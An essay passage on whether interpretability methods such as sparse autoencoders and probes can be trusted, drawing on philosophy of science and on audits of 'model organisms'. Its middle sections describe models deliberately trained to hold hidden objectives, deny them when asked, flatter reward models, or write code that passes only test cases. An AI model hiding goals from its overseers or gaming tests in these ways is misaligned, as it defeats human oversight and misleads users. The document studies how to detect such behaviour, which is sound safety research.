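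The automatic interpretability score was quite steady, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around an average of 0.839, but a steady score can still be consistently wrong. Chanin could not compare this score with the truth because his artificial features have no meanings for a language model to describe. The comparison with random networks is better evidence about the score, which did poorly there.

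### Three scientific standards

A wider comparison of methods comes from Lee and colleagues, who argue that interpretability claims should meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if researchers get the same result when they repeat the work or make small changes to the conditions. And it is predictive if it implies what the model will do in cases nobody has examined. They grade four families of methods:

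| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, so a doctor can correct a wrong concept and see the diagnosis change. "Attention" here means explaining a model's answers by which parts of the input it attends to. None of the four clearly meets all three standards.

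Lee and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement rather than by experiment, and some are open to dispute. Probing gets a yes for reproducibility, but Shire and Kim saw one probe's false alarm rate rise from 1 to 15 per cent after an update to its model. Fazl Barez co-wrote both the paper by Lee and colleagues and two of the critical works described earlier, so the table is not an entirely independent opinion.

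The "no" for SAEs has stronger support. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Retraining may produce different features partly because the standard penalty does not always favour one set over another. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a satirical song about interpretability, Christopher Potts points out that an SAE can incur the same penalty whether it puts a concept in one feature or splits it across several. For example, one feature with strength 1 has the same total as two features with strength 0.5. A researcher who found "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage" in one SAE might therefore find two narrower features, or none, in the next.

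### Whether the results defeat the method

A critic could conclude that SAEs have lost whatever standing they had, because their supporters cited scores that random baselines can nearly match. A defender could reply that an overrider system is meant to find such faults, and that people still trust their eyesight even though yellow lamps make white objects look yellow.

The results weaken the argument from high scores to correct labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives even odds that a feature reflects something the model learned. She believes that such features get a high score 90 per cent of the time and other features only 20 per cent of the time. A high score then raises her confidence to about 82 per cent. After reading about the random networks, she raises her estimate for the other features to 85 per cent. Her confidence after a high score should now be only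 about 51 per cent, because the score is almost no evidence either way.

How much credit SAEs lose from these results depends on how much they had to begin with. On Alston's 1991 view, they had none to lose, so the results show only that one proposed proof of their reliability does not work. On Mullen's view, the scores might have helped answer the objection that new methods usually fail, but they no longer can. On either view, a high score is not a reason to believe a label.

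Whatever she learned by suppressing the feature still holds, because it did not depend on an interpretability score. Any evidence for the label from conversations that separate lying from conflicts with a document also still holds.

The comparison with yellow lamps is too generous to SAEs in one respect, because the man in the shop knows which of his perceptions to doubt. A researcher who learns that random networks produce high scores does not learn from this which of her own features are spurious. If she wanted abstract concepts, she can set aside features that respond to a single word, but many doubtful features may respond to several words. For now, the checks on SAEs are better at showing that a kind of evidence is weak than at sorting good labels from bad ones. These checks do form an overrider system, but it is much less selective than the one people have for colours.

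### Whether the field corrects itself

Research that discredits one of a field's methods can give people more reason to trust the field. Adebayo's test did this for interpretability when it discredited certain saliency maps, because the field's own members had looked for the fault and published it. But researchers' skill at finding mistakes is no reason to trust the discredited method, or to believe a particular label that nobody has checked.

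Interpretability compares well with bite-mark analysis in detecting and correcting its errors. Fearnhead objected to matching teeth to bite marks in 1960, but dentists were still giving such opinions in court decades later. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and within about three years they had published the comparisons with random networks, the partly random baselines and the audit of SAEBench. The leading machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML listed work of this kind in 2026. This is quick, but researchers could have run most of these comparisons at the start, and the idea of randomising a network's weights was already five years old by then.

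Finding an error is also easier than getting people to act on it. Potts recalls that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until prominent insiders began to criticise them, and that opinion then changed "shockingly" fast. He compares the change to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. Potts is not neutral, since he helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. If he is right, researchers were responding partly to who was speaking, much as a religious novice learns to agree with her elders. They may have reached a more accurate view of SAEs, but the same deference could lead them to drop a good method when a few prominent people lose interest in it.

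Potts thinks shared benchmarks would help, because a newcomer with a good result could get attention without belonging to a famous laboratory. He also discusses Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn's opposing view that researchers still working out their field's goals should be free to explore without fixed measures. Chanin's audit gives some support to both sides. A good benchmark could reduce the influence of reputation, but researchers trying to improve their scores on spurious correlation removal might have ended up with worse SAEs.

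Researchers have started to propose fixes. Chanin advises them to stop using the two failed measures and to test the others on more datasets. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new SAE to train all three partly random versions alongside it and report how its results differ from theirs on each test. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that the usual procedure does not separate how interpretable a feature is from how well a language model described it, and propose measures that do not require a description.

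These repairs do not yet cover every method. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, the networks from which attribution graphs developed, and do not claim that their results would apply to them. The researcher in the parcel case also cannot learn from better average scores whether her own feature is sound. She could at least train a second SAE from a different random start to see whether a similar feature appears, then check whether the feature is active when a customer lies without using any of the words that activated it before.

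## Testing a new method where the answer is known

The researcher in the parcel case could also try her method on models for which somebody already knows the answer, much as people test a thermometer in melting ice. If an interpretability method finds a fact that somebody deliberately trained into a model, and doesn't find it in models that lack it, this is evidence for the method, whatever its age or popularity. It is the most direct evidence available for a new method, which Alston would not accept without proof.

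### Planting a fact and hiding it

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the shop's assistant aims to save money regardless of what customers deserve. She cannot train a probe for this because nobody has a record of the assistant's intentions. A colleague can create such a record by making 40 copies of the assistant. He trains 20 of them to look for excuses to refuse large refunds and to deny this if anyone asks. He trains the other 20 for just as long on ordinary conversations about refunds, so that the researcher can't identify the first 20 by signs of recent training. After checking that only the first 20 look for excuses and deny it, he shuffles all 40 and gives them to her unlabeled. She applies her method to each copy and writes down her answers before he reveals which copies belong to which group.

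She has to count false alarms as well as hits, because a method that always returned "yes" would find all 20 planted copies. She also needs a second group of testers who can talk to the copies but cannot use the method. If they found 17 of the 20 with no more false alarms than she had, her method would have added almost nothing.

Suppose she finds 18 of the 20 planted copies and raises a false alarm on 2 of the 20 clean ones. Her hit rate is 90 per cent, but with so few copies the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. Her false alarm rate is 10 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 32 per cent.

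These results look good, but suppose that only 1 assistant in 100 really has this aim. Among 10,000 assistants, 100 have it and the method finds 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 10 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 990 assistants. The proportion of positive results that are right is

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.08.

The proportion of positive results that are right depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which is still uncertain. With the hit rate still at 90 per cent, that proportion would be about 42 per cent at the bottom of the interval for false alarms and 3 per cent at the top. For a positive result to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it was that low, she would need to test about 330 clean copies without a single false alarm. A trial with many planted models and few clean ones is therefore a poor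 guide to how far to trust an alarm.

The 8 per cent applies to an assistant picked at random. If the manager already had good reasons to suspect his own assistant and put the chance at 50 per cent, the same positive result would raise it to 90 per cent.

### Blind audits

Researchers call models with a deliberately planted behaviour *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model organism to four teams who did not know its hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), among other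 techniques, and identified the objective by inspecting active features. This was a real success, but all four teams examined the same model, so it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed with others.

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some were easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in special circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess. Some models were trained only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while others were also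 penalised for answers that gave the behaviour away.

The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made 10 predictions, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

With chat alone the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent, and it did not require access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations did worse, and their usefulness depended on how the behaviour had got into the model:

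| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of tools using internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points better than chat alone |
| Conversations | Imitation | Roughly no change |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points worse |

The four groups contain the same number of models, so the average effect over all 56 was close to zero. But SAEs clearly helped in one case, where the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

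Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that only worked for the test cases. One of the model's active features was about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may narrow this gap between what the tools reveal and what the agent uses. If so, the audits underestimate what a skilled user could learn from the tools, though they may accurately measure how well the tools work with the current agent.

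A later tool did much better on some of the same models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. On the models trained with documents, an agent with this tool found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. So access to internals can add a lot to chat, but it is less clear that it adds anything to the best behavioural tool, which had already found 87 and 83 per cent in the two groups of models trained with documents. The comparison is rough because different people ran the experiments, and the newer tool's makers tested it themselves.

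### What the audits leave out

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent always had to make predictions, so it would have listed ten hidden behaviours even for an untouched model. The success rates are therefore hit rates and don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms. False alarms are a danger with at least one of the tools, an earlier version of honesty steering, because the steered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have. With that tool, the agent succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of audits.

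The known answer was also a fact about behaviour. The researchers knew that a model criticised AI regulation, but not which of its activations represented regulation or how they affected its replies. When the agent found this behaviour with the help of SAEs, it used the features to choose questions for the model, then confirmed the behaviour by reading the answers. Its success supports using SAEs to suggest questions, but gives much less support for trusting a feature's label without questioning the model.

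A test of that practice needs a known answer about the model's internals. The Othello network comes closer to this, since researchers knew where the tiles were and could check each square that the probe reported. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs come closer still, because they had chosen every feature themselves. But both cases are much simpler than a shop assistant. In general, the more realistic the model, the less anyone knows about its internals before applying the method.

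### Prediction and control

A method can also gain support from correct predictions about what will happen to a model that nobody has specially prepared. Alston described this kind of self-support for perception, where it is circular because we check the predictions with our senses.

Interpretability researchers can avoid this circle. Suppose the researcher believes that a feature represents "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage". She predicts that strengthening it will make the assistant suspicious of an honest customer, then strengthens it and reads the reply. Reading the reply relies on her eyesight and her understanding of English, but not on SAEs, so the result is independent evidence about the label. The circle would return if she judged the experiment by whether another feature, labelled "suspicion", became active.

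A successful prediction still supports only the beliefs the researcher needed to make it. The fishing villagers could predict storms from the colour of the sky, although they were wrong about the sea god. Her prediction might succeed because the feature makes the assistant unfriendly to everyone, so she should also predict what will not change, for example that the assistant will still answer a question about opening hours politely.

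Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested control on a large scale. They took 500 concepts for each task from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma models. For each concept, they tried to make the model work it into its answers to unrelated instructions, which researchers call *steering*. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

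3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a passage. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average scores were:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
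| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. The researcher averages the activations for passages that contain the concept, subtracts the average for passages that don't, and uses the result as a direction. This method outperformed the SAE features with published labels at both tasks.

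The better performance of prompting doesn't show that SAE labels are false. Developers train models to follow instructions, so we would expect prompting to work well even for someone who knows nothing about a model's internals. The detection scores cast more doubt on the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used examples to choose a feature for each concept, the average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs often contained a feature that detected the concept well, but the label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were at least partly why the SAEs did badly.

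However, even a good detection score is weak evidence that a method has read anything from the model. A classifier that counted the words in each passage, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. The steering test is harder to pass this way because the method has to change what the model does.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels make SAEs much better at steering. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 feature-tag pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but it still did not match prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a "partial rebuttal". They also present choosing the steering strength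 separately for each feature as a change from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues say they had already done this for each concept. The improvement therefore probably came more from the choice of features and labels.

One result is good evidence for the labels. The original procedure checked whether a feature affected the model's output, but without this check the features steered the model almost as well. Labels based only on when a feature was active therefore predicted the effect of strengthening it. This prediction could easily have failed, since it required the model to do what the label said.

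But Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best matches from SAEs with about 131,000 features each, so their success with those matches is little evidence about the other features. They also needed people to supply the topics in advance, which gives up part of the advantage that SAEs were supposed to have over probes. Their results support belief in labels that somebody has matched to tagged examples in this way, but not in ordinary labels, which a language model writes after reading a few passages. The researcher in the parcel case has an ordinary label, which she could try to improve by checking the feature against conversations that people have tagged for lying.

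### From planted facts to natural ones

Most known-answer tests use facts that somebody planted, but the manager wants to know about an assistant shaped by ordinary training. The test results help him only if the method works about as well in cases where nobody planted anything. Researchers have several reasons to doubt that it does.

A planted behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to keep a secret word. One can often find the word by reading which concepts are active just before the model replies and picking out those that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, a planted aim of saving money might show up as a concept of profit in a conversation about a broken kettle. But if the assistant refuses a refund because the parcel was signed for, the signature is already in the conversation, so we would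 expect the model to represent it whether or not it caused the refusal.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects the results. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. The results of four interpretability techniques still varied widely between versions. One method mixed the quirk into an original stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, and quirks planted this way were often harder to detect. The techniques usually did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's replies. The researchers left SAEs out of the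 main comparison because they gave so little usable signal.

A method that fails to find planted facts may still find natural ones, because planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities, and the damage can make the behaviour harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and trained new versions with the same rules but less damage. They then tried nine tools on both. For one of them, the logit lens, which shows the words that an activation would favour if the model stopped computing there, the gains were larger where the new version had recovered more of its general ability. Similarly, among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, success with the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

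These findings are compatible, because how realistically a model learns a behaviour doesn't determine whether it loses abilities. Together they mean we can't correct for the artificiality of planted cases just by lowering every score.

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looked for odd behaviour. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Experiments like this create a known answer for a behaviour that arose naturally, since anyone can see whether the edit changed the behaviour.

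They then asked a second agent to read a conversation and estimate the probability that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Some versions of this agent could also use one of three tools: SAEs, activation oracles, or a natural language autoencoder, the newer method that describes activations in words. All three had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but here none of them made the agent's estimates better than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues changed the agent's underlying model, and when they had an AI system spend a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

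The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder produced a description saying that one thing caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered. The agent had to guess whether a concept active near the behaviour was responsible for it.

This is the best available evidence on transfer, and it is negative for these three tools. It is somewhat more credible because Adam Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped develop the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail. But the test excluded activation patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain.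 Interpretability might do better on behaviours that no such edit could explain, but its answers there would be hard to check.

A defender could say that researchers use such tools to suggest causes, not to choose between them. But in four published cases where the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess it from a description of the behaviour. These cases therefore don't show that researchers needed the tool, though it might have led them to investigate that cause sooner.

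### What would support the step

Doubt about whether test results carry over should lower the researcher's confidence even if her method did well on the planted copies. Suppose she starts with even odds that the assistant aims to save money, and her method gives a positive result. If the test results carry over, with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, her confidence should rise to 90 per cent. But suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they don't carry over, and that the method would then give a positive result half the time whether or not the assistant has the aim. The chance of a positive result is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the assistant has the aim, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it doesn't. Her confidence should rise only to 70 per cent.

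She could reduce the doubt by planting the aim in several different ways. If the method works on copies trained with conversations, with documents and with altered versions of the original training data, its success probably doesn't depend on a trace left by any one kind of training. Ordinary training may still differ from all three. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend something similar because nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best imitates what auditors will face in future models.

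The planted copies should also resemble the original assistant. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a planted model has kept its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and that neither its reasoning nor its activations give the planting away on unrelated prompts. If a copy fails these checks, its maker can average its weights with those of the original,

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted,

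where q lies between 0 and 1. A lower q repairs more of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues used this technique on models with biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up from ordinary data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman.

Knowing why the method succeeded would help even more. If it found the planted aim by detecting an out-of-place concept, the researcher should expect it to miss an aim that fits naturally into conversations about refunds. She can also test whether the method is responding to the training rather than the aim by having her colleague train the clean copies just as much on a harmless habit, such as mentioning the weather. If the method reports an aim of saving money in those copies too, it is probably responding to the training.

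None of this fully replaces success on natural cases, and developers could collect more of them. In one of the four published cases, a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because its training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. An engineer who finds such data by searching the training set learns the cause without using an interpretability method. Before announcing it, she could ask one group of testers to explain the behaviour with the method and another to explain it without. Collecting a few dozen such cases might take years, but each would test the method on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

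## What can support a method when no known answer is available

Until someone collects such cases, researchers will have to judge many outputs without knowing the right answer. Other scientists have been in this position. Biologists had to decide whether to believe what they saw through microscopes when they had no other way to see inside a cell, and physicists improved their thermometers when nobody had a correct one to compare them with.

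### Agreement between methods

Ian Hacking's chapter *Microscopes*, from his 1983 book on the philosophy of experiment, describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The dots might have been part of the cell, or artefacts produced by the instrument or the preparation. It was reasonable to worry about artefacts, since microscopists in the 1860s were still arguing about globules that turned out to be artefacts.

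Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected the dense bodies to be artefacts too. Slices of platelet sit on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so a biologist can find the same part of a cell again with another instrument. Skaer compared electron microscope pictures of the slices with pictures of the same slices under fluorescent light. The dense bodies were in the same places in both, and within five minutes he knew he had been wrong.

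Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same pattern of dots when nothing in the cell had that pattern. He grants that such agreement is not conclusive, but it can count as evidence even without the right theory of either instrument. He describes a microscope for large molecules that physicists first thought recorded shadows. They kept believing its pictures after finding that it recorded diffraction. This is encouraging for interpretability, where the theory behind several methods is still in dispute.

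Suppose that a probe, an SAE and an attribution graph all indicate that the shop's assistant represents the customer as lying. The three methods can support one another even though they all read the same model's activations, just as both microscopes looked at the same platelet, but only if they can go wrong for different reasons. Barez and colleagues explain that probes and SAEs both usually treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that researchers usually build attribution graphs from SAEs or transcoders. If the model represents lying in some other way, all three could miss it or pick up the same substitute.

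Barez and colleagues consider the assumption that models represent concepts as directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their evidence that it holds for some concepts includes the success of probes, SAEs and steering along single directions. But each of these methods looks only for directions, so their success reveals little about how many concepts they miss.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the assumption behind three methods holds for lying. If it holds, the methods err independently, and each gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time when the model represents the customer as lying and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it fails, all three respond to the same superficial pattern in the conversation, and half the time they all give a positive result, whatever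 the model represents. A researcher who starts from even odds should be 78 per cent confident that the model represents the customer as lying after one positive result, and 82 per cent after two. After a third, her confidence should fall slightly, to 81 per cent, because the extra agreement also makes a shared mistake more likely. If she had been certain of the assumption, three positive results would have raised her confidence to 99.9 per cent.

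In the *AxBench* results, methods that read the same activations sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. Difference in means and well-chosen SAE features both detected concepts in passages well, so they must have agreed about most passages. But counting words worked about as well, so the agreement probably came from the words in the passages. SAE features with the published labels did much worse, which means they often disagreed with difference in means. Wu and colleagues could tell which method was at fault because they knew which passages contained each concept. Without that knowledge, they would have learned only that at least one method was wrong.

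Patching is a better method to pair with a probe, because replacing a whole activation does not require concepts to be directions, and the researcher can read the resulting reply directly. Hacking likewise thinks that microscopists become convinced by interfering with a specimen as well as looking at it. A biologist who injects fluid into part of a cell and watches the needle go in has more reason to believe that the part is where it appears to be. The researcher should also use different conversations for different methods, because a badly chosen set could mislead every method in the same way, just as a dye can damage a cell and create structures that any microscope would then show.

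Even excellent agreement would leave some of her questions unanswered. Skaer's pictures established that the dots were in the platelets, but Hacking says one has to turn to biochemistry to find out what they were. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In the parcel case, every method might correctly detect that the concepts of the customer and of lying are active, although the model is representing that the customer is *not* lying, or only considering the possibility that she is.

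### Thermometers without a standard

Early physicists could not observe temperature directly, so they inferred it from something they could see, such as the height h of a column of mercury. For this they needed to know the function f in

T = f(h),

but to discover f by experiment they would already have had to know T. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, illustrates how much depended on the choice of liquid. If one marks the freezing and boiling points of water on each thermometer and divides the space between them evenly, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

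In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to supply a known answer for testing thermometers. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and calculated that the mixture should be at the midpoint, or 40 degrees on his scale of 80. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Researchers who plant a fact in a model can face a similar problem, because they may need a theory of representation to say exactly what they have planted.

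Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, since a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this comparability. Regnault tested for it by varying details that should have made no difference. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 354.0 and 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees, so he chose air for high temperatures.

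A faulty instrument can help in making a better one. Regnault's air thermometer, for example, had thin tubes whose temperature he measured with mercury thermometers, the type he had just rejected. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held so little air that errors there would hardly affect the result, and mercury thermometers were accurate enough at such low temperatures. The test was also whether the final readings agreed, so it did not matter how Regnault had obtained them.

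An interpretability researcher could work in a similar way. She might collect the conversations on which a mediocre probe and an SAE feature disagree, read them, correct the labels in her training set and train a new probe. This is a correction because she reads the conversations. If she instead trained the probe to match the feature and then relabelled the feature to match the probe, the two would agree more after every round even if neither had anything to do with lying.

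The simplest counterpart of Regnault's test is to train a method several times from different random seeds and compare the results. SAEs do badly on this test because most of their features change with the seed. But comparing features may be too harsh, since two SAEs might divide the same concepts into different features and still agree about what the model represents. It would be fairer to train ten SAEs, have people label each one without seeing the others, and use each one to judge whether the assistant represents the customer as lying. Regnault's principle applies to that question because, in any one sense of "represents", the model either does so or doesn't.

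Probes can pass the seed test too easily. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, so every seed leads to practically the same probe. To learn anything, the researcher has to vary something else that should not matter, such as the topic of the training examples, by training one probe on disputes about parcels and another on disputes about kettles.

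Ten probes could also agree with each other and all be wrong. If the liars in every training set are angrier than the honest customers, the probes may detect anger instead of lying. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* makes the same point about Regnault, who had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct. According to further NYU notes on Chang's book, Regnault had not established that air expands evenly as it gets hotter. If several types of thermometer had each given consistent readings within the type but different readings from the other types, comparability would also have given no reason to choose one of them.

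Consistency within a type is therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for confirming them. Agreement between types adds further support. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics preferred other standards, such as the time a hot object took to cool or the expansion of air. Chang judges that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Since they relied on different physical processes, this agreement was a respectable reason to prefer them.

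### Indicators of reliability

In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Durán (2025) defends a view he calls computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, in much the same sense as Alston's. Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three groups: technical performance, such as accuracy on validation data; connection with scientific knowledge and expertise; and the "social construction of reliability", by which he means the debates, tests and replications through which a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm. He proposes this as an alternative to looking inside algorithms, but the methods people use to look inside them are also algorithms, so his indicators could apply to those methods too.

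One of Durán's cases shows why good test results may not be enough to support a method. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954, where chance is 0.5. When they assigned the labels at random as a baseline, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because they had not connected the facial traits with anything known about crime. A probe for lying could score just as well, and pass the same baseline, by detecting a peculiarity of the researcher's dataset.

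In another case, a model predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to die or return to hospital. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate. But physicians expected the predictions to assume that everyone received the same care, and care actually differed with a patient's background. Someone who concluded from the rating that asthmatics needed less care could have made a dangerous mistake. An interpretability method with accurate outputs can mislead in the same way if its users think those outputs answer a different question.

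Durán brings social establishment back in a smaller role. He counts a history of successful use as an indicator because practices with visible success tend to endure while others disappear. This is very close to Alston's argument from persistence and has the same weakness, since an unreliable practice can also have visible success, as bite-mark comparison did in court. But Durán treats past use as one indicator among many, none of them decisive, and his main social example involves an argument rather than a growing number of users.

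For example, researchers used a program from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the concern, and work on the drug continued with a clearer idea of whom it might harm. The objectors contributed much more than another thousand satisfied users of the program would have, because they knew about a danger that the original proposal had not dealt with. The dispute over SAEs is valuable for the same reason, whichever side turns out to be right.

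Computational reliabilism does not tell us what to conclude when the indicators conflict. The long history of sparse coding supports an SAE label a little, and the random baselines weaken that support a good deal, but the field's willingness to publish those baselines counts in favour of the field. Durán admits that he has no complete account of how to rank or weigh the indicators. A defender and a critic of SAEs could therefore agree about every indicator and still disagree about whether to believe the label. The list of indicators is more useful for finding checks that nobody has carried out, such as asking people who know how customers lie whether the training examples are realistic.

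### Presuppositions that need no evidence

In *Warrant for Nothing*, Crispin Wright (2004) argues that we may trust some things without any evidence for them. Someone who counts the books on a shelf presupposes that his eyes and memory are working and that no books appear or vanish as he counts. He could have his eyes tested, but he would then have to rely on them to read the results. Wright thinks it cannot be irresponsible to have some unchecked presuppositions, since every inquiry has them.

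He proposes that we are entitled to trust a presupposition of an inquiry if three conditions hold. First, we have no sufficient reason to believe it is false. Second, any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end. Third, we need the inquiry, or at least have nothing to lose by trying it. His proposal is much stricter than Mullen's view that merely forming a belief gives it some initial standing.

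Wright tests the proposal on the example of a man who predicts the winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling dice for each horse. The man is not entitled to trust his dice, because anyone could discredit them by watching the races, and we have more reason to trust our eyes than the dice. A researcher can likewise check an SAE label by suppressing the feature and reading the assistant's replies, and she has more reason to trust her reading than the label. She also has a specific reason to doubt the label, since published labels have often pointed to the wrong features. She is therefore not entitled to skip the experiment and rely on the SAE, though she may trust her eyes when she runs it.

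In a later paper, *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) lists the reliability of instruments among the things people typically take for granted. But he thinks that someone who claims good grounds for a belief can't remain neutral about such a condition once another person has raised it. If a colleague asks the researcher whether her labels are accurate, she can't answer that she has no opinion and needs none.

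Claims about hidden intentions are harder to support, because there may be no more secure method for checking them. Wright discusses a similar case, a supposed faculty for learning about other possible worlds, whose results nobody could compare with the facts. He allows that we might be entitled to trust our basic sense of what is possible, but denies that this would entitle us to any particular theory of what possibilities are. By the same reasoning, even if we were entitled to read intentions from activations, that would not entitle us to the theory that intentions are directions in activation space.

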